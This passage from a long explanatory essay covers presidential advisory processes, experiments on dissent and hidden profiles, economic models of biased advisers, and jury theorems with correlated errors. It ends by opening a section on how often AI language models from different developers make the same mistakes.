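A week later Johnson announced that he would send more troops. In his memoirs, excerpted in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, he wrote that everyone had shared Ball's anxieties, but that most had worried more about the consequences of pulling out. He thought Ball had not made a convincing enough case or offered a workable alternative.

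The meeting looks a lot like the debates George wanted. A sincere opponent of the plan presented a real alternative, and the president invited it, listened to it and asked questions. But Ball was one man against several departments, and Bundy did nothing to find him allies. The debate also came late, seven months after the decision to escalate in two phases, which Logevall dates to early December 1964 in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam*. By July, Ball had to persuade Johnson to reverse a policy, which is harder than persuading a president not to start one. In a passage that Pfiffner quotes, Burke and Greenstein conclude that Johnson's approach put "a damper on the openness of exchange" without shutting off disagreement altogether.

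### What two decisions can prove

The comparison fits George's theory, but it can't establish that better advice kept Eisenhower out of the war. The two presidents faced different choices. In 1954 the French were doing the fighting and Eisenhower could decline to join them, whereas Johnson would have had to withdraw troops who were already there. Eisenhower was also a retired general and could doubt his military advisers more confidently than Johnson could.

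Johnson had domestic reasons too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* argues that he expected Congress to kill the Great Society, his programme of social reform, if he backed away in Vietnam. If that belief determined his choice, a better-organised debate about guerrilla warfare would have made little difference.

Hindsight also affects how people judge the two meetings, because they know the war ended in defeat after more than 58,000 Americans had died. If McNamara's plan had worked within a year, historians might now praise Johnson for adjourning a meeting so that its lone dissenter could prepare his case. Eisenhower's decision looks wise partly because of what happened to Johnson. But the 1954 discussions also produced the plan for a Southeast Asian alliance, which became one of the commitments Johnson felt he had to honour.

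A good process can lead to a bad result, and a president can ignore good advice. In the year before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, George W. Bush overcame the reservations of his secretary of state, Colin Powell, many army officers, and two of his father's closest advisers. Pfiffner attributes this largely to Bush's will and political skill. Bush very likely knew the objections when he went to war. Eisenhower recognised the limits of his own staff system, writing that organisation could not make "a successful leader out of a dunce", though it could reduce the chances of failure.

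### Ford's board and Carter's adviser

Gerald Ford's administration came closer to using George's system routinely. In 1974 Ford created an Economic Policy Board to bring him economic questions from across the government. William Simon, the Treasury secretary, chaired the board and spoke for it in public, while William Seidman, an assistant to the president, managed its daily work. This kept the spokesman's job separate from the manager's, much as George had recommended.

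Roger Porter, who worked for the board, later wrote a book about it comparing multiple advocacy with two alternatives. In the first, which he called adhocracy, the president hands out assignments case by case, as Franklin Roosevelt liked to do. In the second, centralised management, the White House staff do most of the analysis and filter what the departments send. Porter thought the board had made multiple advocacy work. He knew the board better than any outsider could, but he was also judging his own office.

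The method may suit economic policy better than war, because the same departments argue about taxes, trade and farm prices month after month. An official who misrepresents a colleague's position has to face that colleague at the next meeting. An official who loses one argument can hope to win a later one, a chance Ball did not have with Vietnam.

Moens considers the first two years of Jimmy Carter's presidency a close approximation of multiple advocacy and examines four issues from that period. In 1977 Carter proposed much deeper cuts in nuclear weapons than American and Soviet negotiators had been discussing, and the Soviet Union rejected them. Somalia then invaded Ethiopia's Ogaden region, and Soviet and Cuban forces came to Ethiopia's aid. Carter also established full diplomatic relations with China, and the Shah of Iran, an important ally, lost his throne.

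Moens's *Foreign Policy Under Carter* (1990) presents these cases as stages in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, changed from a broker between other advisers into an advocate. George would have expected that change to spoil the process. But Moens blames the system's collapse on Brzezinski's disregard for the free flow of information and for the other advisers' right to take part, rather than on his opinions, diplomacy or public speaking. Moens thinks George was too strict in prohibiting the last two.

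Moens also found that debate did not produce several options when the advisers already held similar views. A custodian can't organise a debate between advisers who agree, so the president has to look for a reasonable range of opinion when he appoints them. Even a varied team may not be enough for long. Pfiffner cites William Newmann's finding that most presidents start with a fairly formal process and gradually come to rely on a few people they trust.

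The China negotiations complicate any simple lesson, because they succeeded even though Carter confined the final stage to a very small circle. A larger group might have leaked them, and opponents in Congress might have stopped them. The secrecy also kept other officials from correcting the circle's mistakes, but it is difficult to point to a disaster that followed.

In May 2025 Donald Trump made his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, acting national security adviser as well, combining the two jobs whose holders had fought under Carter. Only Henry Kissinger had held both posts at once before, from 1973 to 1975. Someone who holds both argues for the State Department and is also supposed to make sure that its rivals get a fair hearing. Combining the posts partly answers Destler's complaint that a neutral custodian would lack authority. But a secretary of defence who thought that the process favoured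 the State Department could complain only to the president.

### Counting deliberations

To look beyond a handful of famous decisions, Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub collected records of 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their foreign policy advisers from 1947 to 1988, and published their results in 2024. They estimated how hawkish each official was, meaning how ready to use force. Hawkish officials gave more hawkish advice, and presidents were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated the discussion. This remained true after the researchers accounted for the president's own leanings.

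The result matters for George's scheme because it is evidence against the view that presidents decide first and hold meetings for show. If they did, the mix of advisers should make little difference once the president's own views are taken into account. The study can't completely rule out that presidents who are already moving towards confrontation invite more hawks. It also measures only which way decisions went, and confrontation is sometimes the right choice.

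Schub had earlier examined about 5,400 documents from American crises during the Cold War. Officials' departments affected the information they supplied, but did not reliably predict whether they would favour force. Diplomats said more about an opponent's politics, and defence officials said more about its military strength. George wanted officials from different departments in the debate partly for this reason. A president who replaced the secretary of state with a second general might hear the same recommendation, but would probably learn less about the opponent's politics.

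### When the group already has the answer

Thirty years after his original article, George reviewed the evidence with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped officials uncover avoidable errors, but that administrations had applied the method so unevenly that it was hard to evaluate. They also drew on psychology, where an experimenter can decide who knows what, who disagrees, and which answer is correct.

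In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that a group can choose badly even when its members together know enough to choose well. They gave four-person groups a choice in which the full information clearly favoured one option. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose that option. When the researchers divided the information so that each member's share favoured a worse option, only 18 per cent did. Psychologists call this division of information a hidden profile.

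Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups find the right option, but it didn't. When all four members of a group received information favouring the same wrong option, 24 per cent of groups found the right one. When two members received information favouring one wrong option and the other two received information favouring another, only 12 per cent did.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested the idea again with better control over who disagreed. They asked students to choose a long-distance pilot for an airline from four candidates. Each candidate had ten characteristics, such as the ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all. Candidate C had seven good characteristics and three bad, while the other three each had four good and six bad. Of 71 students who saw all the characteristics,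 87 per cent chose C.

The researchers gave each student only some of the facts. For each of the three weaker candidates, students learned all the good points but only two of the six bad ones. For C, they learned all three bad points but only three of the seven good ones, so C looked worse than the others. Of 83 students who saw only this partial information, 11 per cent chose C. A vote without discussion would have produced a confident majority for the wrong pilot, or at best a split between several wrong ones.

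The students studied their profiles, privately named their favourite candidates and then gave back the sheets. The researchers then used those preferences to form groups of three, which had to reach a unanimous decision. They analysed 135 groups:

| What the members believed before discussion | Groups that chose the right pilot |
|---|---|
| All had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
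| They disagreed, but nobody favoured the right candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one favoured the right candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for almost 26 minutes on average, against 15 for groups that began in agreement, and they mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts instead of 54 per cent. In one of the unanimous groups, the members announced their preferences and chose the candidate they all liked without mentioning any facts. It made no difference to the final decision whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another.

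The agreement in the second row of the table resembles the kind that George warned presidents about. Each member had honestly judged the facts he had, and each heard two other people confirm his judgment. The last row shows how much it helps when someone argues for the best option. Even so, 16 of those 42 groups chose a different option, although a member had been right from the start.

The comparison between the second and third rows only just passed the usual statistical test, so the true benefit of disagreement alone could be much smaller. The researchers could not assign students fully at random because they had to find enough people who preferred C. They also told the groups that a correct answer existed and that each member knew something the others did not. A president gets no such assurance, and his advisers may deliberately withhold what they know.

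### Assigned and sincere dissent

Managers who want disagreement often assign people to disagree. They may appoint a devil's advocate or use dialectical inquiry, in which one side presents a plan and the other builds a rival plan from opposing assumptions. The two sides then argue about which assumptions to keep. Dialectical inquiry is closer to George's scheme, because the opposition has to offer its own plan.

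Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared both methods with groups that simply sought consensus. The groups with structured conflict made better recommendations and identified better assumptions, and dialectical inquiry did best on assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either kind of conflict produced significantly better work than their own members had managed on average. A group could therefore do better by arguing than by taking the advice of one member chosen at random.

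Experiments have produced conflicting results about which method is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on both methods in a meta-analysis and found, as De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report, that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not.

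The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigned dissent could replace sincere dissent. She describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table separated by partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All favoured a low award. Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but that the researchers had written in advance. Some participants read arguments for a high award from someone who seemed to believe in it. Others read the same arguments from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

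When the participants wrote down their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate, who was supposed to make them question their views, mainly produced more arguments for what they already believed.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if people knew what she really thought. In one version she privately agreed with the majority, in another she believed the position she had to argue, and in a third nobody knew her opinion. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then suggested as many solutions as they could. None of the three versions made a significant difference, but a sincere dissenter reading from the same script led people to think of more and better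 solutions.

The most surprising result came from the version with the sincere devil's advocate. She believed what she said and everyone knew it. The only difference from ordinary dissent was that the experimenter had asked her to say it. Nemeth suggests that people don't engage with someone who is playing a part, because they can't change that person's mind. That may explain why Ball failed to persuade Johnson's colleagues, who treated him as their official devil's advocate even though he meant what he said.

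Nemeth's results and Schwenk's are less contradictory than they look. Schwenk mostly compares devil's advocacy with having no organised opposition, while Nemeth compares it with a person who really disagrees. The experiments also measure different things. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, and a group can think of many creative solutions without choosing a good one. A formal devil's advocate may help just by making a group list its assumptions, which requires no sincerity. George and Stern, drawing on the political evidence, similarly thought devil's advocacy helped a little against conformity but was hard to carry out well.

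A president with sincere opponents on his staff should therefore use them. If he has none, a devil's advocate is probably better than no dissent when the question has checkable assumptions, such as how quickly an enemy can bring up reinforcements. But a devil's advocate may be worse than no dissent if the exercise lets everyone believe they have examined a decision when they have only defended it.

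### The cost of arguing

*Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment in which groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but developed more personal conflict. It warns that the conflict might make the decision harder to carry out. Destler had raised the same worry about presidents and their cabinets.

Studies of working teams outside the laboratory are less encouraging than the experiments. De Dreu and Weingart combined 25 samples of teams and estimated that those that disagreed more about the task did somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.23 between disagreement and performance. A larger analysis of 95 samples in 2012 put the correlation at −0.01, practically zero. Yuan, Yin and Sun (2025) added newer studies in *The paradox of team conflict revisited* and again found a negative relationship on average, though it varied greatly between settings.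 Quarrels over personalities, procedures and status were also associated with worse performance.

These correlations don't show that arguing caused the failures, because a team that is missing its deadlines has more to argue about. Many of the studies also rely on members' own reports of conflict, and people may notice it more when things are going badly. In the pilot experiment, by contrast, researchers created disagreement before the discussion began and then checked whether the group found the right answer. De Dreu and Weingart accept that differing opinions at the start can improve a decision, but report that the benefit disappears quickly as conflict intensifies.

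Governments can pass that point too. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making*, use "polythink" for a group whose members see a problem so differently that they become confused, fight and leak information. Some of the problems seen in the laboratory would be smaller in the White House because, as George pointed out, a leader can end the argument by deciding. Others would be larger because advisers have careers to protect. The students choosing a pilot went home after about 100 minutes with nine euros each, while Humphrey and Stassen had to face Eisenhower again at the next meeting.

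## What theory predicts when advisers share interests or errors

The students choosing a pilot all wanted the best candidate but lacked some of the facts, whereas a president's advisers may have the facts and prefer not to share them. Theorists have mostly studied these problems separately. Economists model advisers who know the truth but want to push the decision their way, while theorists of majority voting calculate how often a vote among honest but fallible people gives the right answer. Both kinds of model leave out most of what makes real advisers difficult, but they let us work out exactly when another adviser helps.

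### When nobody can check the advice

Suppose the minister thinks the best height for his dam could be anything from 0 to 100 metres, with every height equally likely. The chief engineer knows the best height exactly, but she always wants the dam to be 10 metres higher than that. The minister knows this, but he can't check what she tells him, and she faces no penalty for lying. Economists call this kind of advice cheap talk.

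If the minister believed her figures, she would add 10 metres to each. If he subtracted 10 metres to correct for this, she would add 20, so he can't trust any exact figure, but he can trust a vaguer answer, such as whether the best height is above or below 30 metres. If she says "below", he builds 15 metres, the middle of that range, and if she says "above", he builds 65. When the best height is exactly 30, she would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. When the best height is lower than 30, she prefers the small dam, and when it is higher, she prefers the large one, so she has no reason to lie.

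This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only their own behaviour. With a slant of 10 metres, the engineer can't credibly be any more precise. The minister's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 18 metres, compared with 29 if he asked nobody. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel started this line of research in 1982 with a model of one adviser.

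In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) ask whether the minister should consult a second adviser. They assume that both advisers know the truth, that everyone knows each adviser's bias, and that the second adviser hears the first one's advice before speaking.

Suppose the second adviser is a building contractor who wants the dam to be 15 metres higher than is best. Krishna and Morgan prove that the minister gains nothing by adding him. The minister needs someone who will object when the engineer exaggerates, but the contractor likes her exaggerations and would go further. He would object only if she recommended too low a dam, which she is never tempted to do. If the contractor's slant were smaller than the engineer's, the minister might as well consult only him.

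Now suppose a finance official replaces the contractor and wants the dam to be 10 metres lower than is best. The engineer says whether the best height is above or below 20 metres, and the official says whether it is above or below 80. The minister can then tell whether the best height is below 20, between 20 and 80, or above 80, and builds 10, 50 or 90 metres respectively. If the reports contradict each other, because the engineer says "below 20" and the official says "above 80", the minister ignores both and builds 50.

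Neither adviser gains by lying. When the best height is 20, the engineer would like 30, which is halfway between the two smaller dams, so she likes them equally. When it is 80, the official would like 70, which is halfway between the two larger ones, so he likes those equally. The minister can believe the engineer when she says the dam should be very low, and the official when he says it should be very high, because each is admitting something they would rather not. The minister's typical error falls from 18 metres to 14.

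The minister still doesn't learn the exact height. Krishna and Morgan prove that two advisers who each speak once can never reveal everything in this setting, though they might if the engineer could answer the official in a second round of debate. If the engineer wanted 25 metres more than is best and the official wanted 25 metres less, the minister could not believe even these rough reports, although the advisers' biases would still be opposed.

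The engineer and the official have little reason to collude, because whichever of the three dams is best, they would never both prefer another. They would need a bribe or a favour to make a deal worthwhile. The engineer and the contractor both want a higher dam, so they can agree on a lie that suits both. Kautilya's two ministers who combine against the king are in this second position.

The timing of the reports also matters. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 1999) describes an equilibrium in which two advisers with the same slant reveal everything because they report at the same time. Suppose the engineer and the contractor each write down a height in private, and the minister builds to the lower one. If the best height is 60 metres and the contractor has written 60, the engineer gains nothing by writing 70, because the minister will build to 60 anyway. The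 same is true for the contractor if the engineer has written 60, so both may as well tell the truth.

This trick is easy to break. If the two advisers meet beforehand and agree to write 70, both are better off, and neither has a reason to back out. If the contractor sees the engineer's figure before he writes his own, she can write 70 and rely on him to confirm it. The Yongzheng emperor's locked boxes guarded against both dangers, but secrecy can't prevent honest mistakes. Battaglini shows that even a small chance of such a mistake makes the equilibrium fail. The minister can then no longer treat the higher figure as a lie and discard it, so an exaggeration has some effect on him.

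Opposed advisers who report simultaneously could also reveal everything they know if their slants were small enough compared with the range of possible heights, such as 10 metres each way. But the minister would have to respond to some disagreements by concluding that the best height was at one extreme, 0 or 100 metres, only because that conclusion would punish whoever had lied. Battaglini doesn't consider this plausible, and it also fails if advisers can make honest mistakes. A minister who could bind himself in advance might instead threaten to do something both advisers hate whenever they disagree. If he couldn't bind himself, they would know that he wouldn't want to carry out the threat once they had disagreed.

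### Evidence the minister can see

Advisers can often back their advice with evidence. The engineer has a drilling report, which she can leave out of the file but can't forge. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the common belief that competition between interested parties with such evidence brings out all the relevant facts. They find that competition is sometimes unnecessary for this and sometimes not enough.

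A rival adviser is unnecessary if the minister is well informed and suspicious. Suppose the engineer wants approval to build, and her report must rate the leakage under the dam as slight, moderate or severe. She will show him the report if the rating is slight, so if she shows him nothing, he can rule out "slight". This gives her a reason to show him a "moderate" rating too, because otherwise he might suspect that the leakage is severe. She then withholds the report only if the rating is severe, so the minister can infer a severe rating when she shows him nothing.

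This works only if the minister knows that someone drilled under the dam, that the engineer has the results, and which decision she favors. He must also think through what her silence means. If he has never heard of the drilling, he won't notice that anything is missing.

An opponent can make up for the minister's ignorance. When the finance official also has the drilling report, the engineer will show it if it helps the case for the dam, and the official will show it if it hurts. The minister doesn't need to know that the report exists or suspect anyone of hiding it. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can replace the decision-maker's knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In other settings, he needs both competing advisers and a good deal of scepticism.

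Rivalry works as a check only if the advisers' interests conflict over the particular fact they might hide. The bribed councillors in Naunton's story had no such conflict, whatever else they disagreed about. The adviser who would gain from revealing the fact must also have access to it. An official who can't see the drilling results can't expose them, however strongly he opposes the dam.

Even if the engineer and the official agree to withhold the report, the minister can protect himself if he knows that a report should exist and treats its absence as bad news. He loses this protection if he relied on their rivalry instead of learning what reports to expect. A minister who consults rival advisers should therefore still ask what evidence he ought to be seeing.

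*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that when evidence takes time or money to produce, extra advisers can leave the decision-maker worse off, even when the advisers' interests conflict. Suppose the engineer has a fairly encouraging report that would take her staff a month to prepare for the minister. She knows he will think worse of the dam if she says nothing. But if a geologist is also reporting, she can expect the geologist's evidence to correct some of that pessimism, so she decides not to have the report prepared. The geologist may reason the same way about her. If instead hiding evidence costs money, for example because the engineer would have to pay people to keep quiet, the effect reverses and each additional adviser makes the others more forthcoming.

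In *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, Hu and Sobel (2018) find that a decision-maker in their setting gains nothing by hearing advisers one after another instead of consulting them independently, though he does not necessarily lose by it. This result is milder than the one for cheap talk, where the arrangement failed if the contractor merely heard the engineer's figure.

### Questions with several parts

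A dam's height is a single number, so advisers who disagree about it can only argue for a higher or lower dam. Most real decisions have several parts, and Battaglini's main result is that in such cases the minister can learn everything from two biased advisers, even if they are very biased and can't prove what they say.

Suppose the minister must decide how high to build the dam and how much to spend on irrigation canals. The engineer wants the dam to be 10 metres too high but agrees with the minister about canals. A farm official wants to spend 10 million too much on canals but agrees with the minister about the height. Both advisers know the right answer to both questions. The minister asks the farm official about the height and the engineer about the canals, and ignores anything else they say. The engineer can't affect the height, and an honest answer about canals gets her the canal budget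 she prefers. The farm official also does best by telling the truth.

Usually each adviser is biased on both questions. Suppose the engineer wants the dam 10 metres higher and the canal budget 2 million larger than is best, while the farm official wants 2 metres and 10 million more, and both consider a metre as important as a million. The minister can still ensure that the engineer gains nothing by misleading him if he lets her report affect only a trade-off in which each extra metre of dam comes with 5 million less for canals. Her bias towards height is five times her bias towards canals, so at that rate the two cancel, and moving away from the best plan in either direction makes her worse off. The farm official's report affects a different trade-off, in which 5 extra metres come with 1 million less for canals. Together the two reports determine both the height and the budget.

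To arrange this, the minister must know the direction of each adviser's slant, though not its strength. This is the kind of thing Charles V tried to teach Philip in his secret letter. The method fails if both slants lie along the same line. A contractor who wanted 20 metres and 4 million more than is best would be no use alongside this engineer, because he wants more of the same mixture. An opponent who wanted exactly 10 metres and 2 million less than is best would be no use either.

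Battaglini, who published the result in 2002, emphasised that it holds however large the conflict of interest is. Earlier models had suggested that a decision-maker learns more from advisers whose wishes are close to his own. In Battaglini's model, two advisers with extreme but different biases can be more useful than two moderate advisers who share the same bias.

The result survives some kinds of collusion. In the simple example, the engineer and the farm official could agree that he will overstate the height by 2 metres and she will overstate the canal budget by 2 million. Both would prefer this to the honest plan. But if he keeps to the agreement, she does better by reporting the canals honestly, since she never wanted the extra spending. He has the same incentive to cheat. Battaglini proves that no such agreement can hold under a standard assumption in these models, that advisers' losses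 grow with the square of the distance from what they want. The agreement would hold if the advisers could sign an enforceable contract, or if one could hold back a payment until the other had lied.

When the advisers report one at a time, the first can generally slant her report in a way that makes the second want to slant his too. The method still works if their biases are at right angles, as when one cares only about height and the other only about canals.

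Battaglini opens with the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the American House of Representatives. Supporters of tighter pollution limits presented a lot of evidence about health and the environment, while opponents talked almost entirely about the economy, especially jobs in the car industry. Congress learned much from both. But the lobbies seem to have argued mostly about the subjects on which they had the strongest slant, whereas the minister in the model asks each adviser about the subject on which that adviser has no slant.

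Laboratory experiments also suggest that decision-makers rarely learn everything, even when theory allows it. Vespa and Wilson, in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, tested this in games with several advisers and several dimensions. Decision-makers learned everything in some settings, but usually they learned only part of the truth. The advisers exaggerated, and the decision-makers used various rules of thumb to interpret what they heard.

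### Who goes looking for evidence

In the models so far, the advisers already know the answer. Real advisers have to find things out, and the decision-maker often can't see how hard they try. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that this is a reason to use two people who argue for opposite conclusions instead of one neutral investigator.

Suppose the minister can build the dam, cancel it or postpone the decision. Anyone who spends a month looking for evidence in favour of the dam has an even chance of finding some, and the same is true of a month spent looking for evidence against it. The minister builds if he sees only favourable evidence, cancels if he sees only unfavourable evidence, and postpones if he sees both or neither. He can't watch anyone work, and he can base a bonus only on his decision.

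A good bonus for a neutral investigator is hard to design. If the minister pays him for a postponement, he can do nothing for two months, find nothing and collect the money. Suppose the minister instead pays him for a decision to build or cancel, and he spends the first month looking for evidence in favour of the dam and finds it. If he then looks for evidence against the dam, he has an even chance of finding some and losing his bonus. So he stops, and the minister approves the dam after hearing only one side.

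Two advocates don't have this problem. The minister pays a bonus to the engineer if he builds and to the finance official if he cancels. The engineer gets nothing if she doesn't search and has a 25 per cent chance of the bonus if she does, because she has to find her evidence and the official has to fail to find his. Both will therefore search as long as the bonus is worth more than four months' work. Neither will volunteer facts that help the other side, but the other side is already looking for them.

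Collusion destroys this advantage. If the engineer and the official secretly agree to share whatever bonus either receives, they have the same incentives as the neutral investigator. Once one of them has found evidence for the dam, the other stops looking for evidence against it, so the minister pays two people to do the work of one.

The argument depends heavily on what the minister can pay for. If he could reward a neutral investigator for every piece of evidence, favourable or not, the investigator would have a reason to keep looking. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that reward information as well as decisions, and still finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, probably because someone who wants a particular result will do some of the work for the sake of that result. George preferred sincere advocates to devil's advocates for a similar reason.

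The minister may benefit from choosing an engineer who shares his goals but sincerely expects the facts to be different from what he expects. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies such an adviser. She searches harder than one who agrees with him, partly because she expects the evidence to bring him round to her view, and partly because he may suspect her of hiding something if she reports nothing. But she also reveals less of what she finds, so the minister has to weigh her extra effort against what she withholds.

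A leader may also do well to accept some bias in an adviser in exchange for more independent information. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, compare a loyal adviser whose information is vague, or overlaps with what the leader already knows, with a more biased adviser who has better or more independent information. Neither is always the better choice. A loyal aide who has read the same papers as the minister can honestly confirm what the minister already believes, but his loyalty won't correct an error in those papers.

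### Majorities of honest advisers

Now suppose that all the advisers are honest and want the minister to get the right answer. In 1785 the French philosopher Condorcet described what happens when such people vote, a result now called the jury theorem. *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2011) credits the mathematician Laplace with the first formal proof, in 1812. The theorem applies to a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that every adviser has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that the advisers' errors are independent. With an odd number of advisers, so that votes can't tie, the majority is then right more often than any single adviser, and its chance of being right gets closer to 100% as advisers are added.

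Suppose three engineers independently judge whether a spillway is large enough, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 per cent. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1 per cent, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. With nine engineers, the same calculation gives 90.1 per cent.

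The theorem also implies that a majority is less reliable than a single adviser when each adviser is more likely to be wrong than right. If each engineer is right only 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because the problem looks easier than it is, the majority of three is right about 35 per cent of the time, and the majority of a larger group is right even less often. When ability is unequal, a majority can be less reliable than its best member. If one engineer is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent, the majority is right about 79 per cent of the time. The minister would do better to listen to the best engineer alone, if he knew who that was.

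Independence is the hardest assumption to meet. Suppose the three engineers all repeat the same colleague's opinion on half of all questions and judge separately on the other half. Each is still right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time when they judge separately and 70 per cent when they repeat the colleague's opinion, for an average of 74.2 per cent. The minister therefore gains 4.2 percentage points over asking one engineer, half the gain from three who always judge separately.

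Their agreement also becomes weaker evidence. If three independent engineers give the same answer, it is correct about 93 per cent of the time. If they share a single opinion half the time, a unanimous answer is correct only about 76 per cent of the time. The minister can't tell the two cases apart, because in both he hears the same answer from three competent engineers.

Advisers who err on different questions can do better as a group than advisers whose errors are independent. Three engineers could each be wrong about 30 per cent of dams, but no two about the same dam, perhaps because each has trouble with a different kind of soil. At least two of them would then be right about every dam, so the majority would never be wrong. A minister who knows his advisers' weaknesses should therefore look for people who fail on different problems, even if none of them is especially good.

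### The effective number of advisers

Statisticians have a simple way to measure how much advisers lose by making the same errors. It is easiest to derive for numerical estimates, such as the hydrologists' estimates of the peak flood. Suppose k hydrologists make estimates with the same variance, v, which measures how widely their errors scatter, and the errors of any two hydrologists have a correlation of r. If r is 0, knowing one hydrologist's error doesn't help predict another's. If r is 1, they always make the same error.

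The average of the estimates adds up k errors and divides by k. The variance of the sum contains k terms of size v, one for each hydrologist, and k(k − 1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by k² gives

variance of the average = v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If n hydrologists were fully independent, the variance of their average would be v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of advisers:

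n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

When r is 0, the effective number is k, so every adviser counts in full. When r is 1, the effective number is 1, however many advisers the minister consults. For values in between, the effective number rises as he adds advisers but never exceeds 1/r.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli found an average error correlation of about 0.39 among nine AI systems. Nine advisers with that correlation have an effective number of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of them would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent advisers. Three advisers with a correlation of 0.2 have an effective number of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.2), or about 2.1. The minister therefore gets almost as much from three fairly independent advisers as from nine who tend to make the same mistakes.

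Suppose each hydrologist's flood estimate is typically wrong by 600 cubic metres per second. Averaging the estimates of nine independent hydrologists would reduce the error to 200. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, averaging reduces it only to about 406, and adding more hydrologists with the same correlation would never bring it below about 375. For the three hydrologists with a correlation of 0.2, the error of the average is about 410.

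The formula comes from survey research, and Kohli credits it to a 1965 book by the statistician Leslie Kish. It assumes the advisers are about equally accurate and every pair is about equally correlated. If six of the nine hydrologists worked in one office and the other three worked alone, the average correlation would not show the difference between the two groups, and the minister might do better by giving each of the six less weight.

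The formula covers only the variance of the advisers' estimates. A constant error they all share, such as one from a faulty gauge, doesn't change that variance, so the average of nine hydrologists' estimates can be badly wrong even when their effective number is high.

The effective number alone also doesn't determine how often a majority will be right. An average depends only on how the advisers' errors are related in pairs, but a majority vote also depends on how often five or more of the nine are wrong together. Two groups with equally good members and the same correlation can therefore have majorities that are right at different rates.

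### Evidence that everyone shares

Advisers can make the same mistake without copying one another. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) conclude that the independence of people's opinions depends on how those people influence one another and on other causes that affect them all, such as shared evidence.

Suppose nine engineers separately judge the spillway from the same flood records. In four cases out of five, the records are typical of the river, and each engineer has an 85 per cent chance of judging correctly. In the fifth case, the records come from unusually dry years, and each engineer has only a 10 per cent chance. Overall, each is still right 70 per cent of the time. A majority of the nine is right more than 99 per cent of the time when the records are typical, but almost never when they are misleading. The majority is therefore right about 79.6 per cent of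 the time, and consulting more engineers can't raise this above 80 per cent.

Here is how often the majority is right in each of these situations, when every adviser is right 70 per cent of the time:

| Number of advisers | Fully independent | All repeat one opinion half the time | All use the same records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.1% | 79.6% |
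| Limit as the number grows | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The last two columns also show that the effective number is a poor guide to how often a majority is right. The majority of nine engineers who share records is right slightly less often than the majority of nine who sometimes repeat one opinion, and the gap widens as the groups grow. The formula predicts a slight advantage for the engineers who share records, because their errors have a correlation of about 0.43, compared with 0.5 for the others.

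Adding advisers can't make up for flaws in the evidence they all share. More engineers can reduce individual mistakes in reading the records, but they can't tell from those records that the years were dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a wider set of results that contradict Condorcet's optimism about large groups. In some, even an enormous group can still be wrong, and in others the best group is quite small.

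The limit also applies to advisers who argue. An advocate can usefully point out that thirty years is a short record, but the minister won't know how high the river has risen until somebody finds older flood marks on the canyon walls. If each of the nine engineers had separate evidence of this kind and was still right only 70 per cent of the time, their majority would be right 90.1 per cent of the time instead of 79.6.

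## How often AI systems from different developers make the same mistakes

Language models from rival companies may make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text, much as the nine engineers all relied on one set of flood records to judge a spillway. Models are easier to study than engineers because a researcher can ask dozens of them thousands of questions with known answers and count how often two models both get a question wrong. Most studies use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with an answer key.

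### When two models are both wrong

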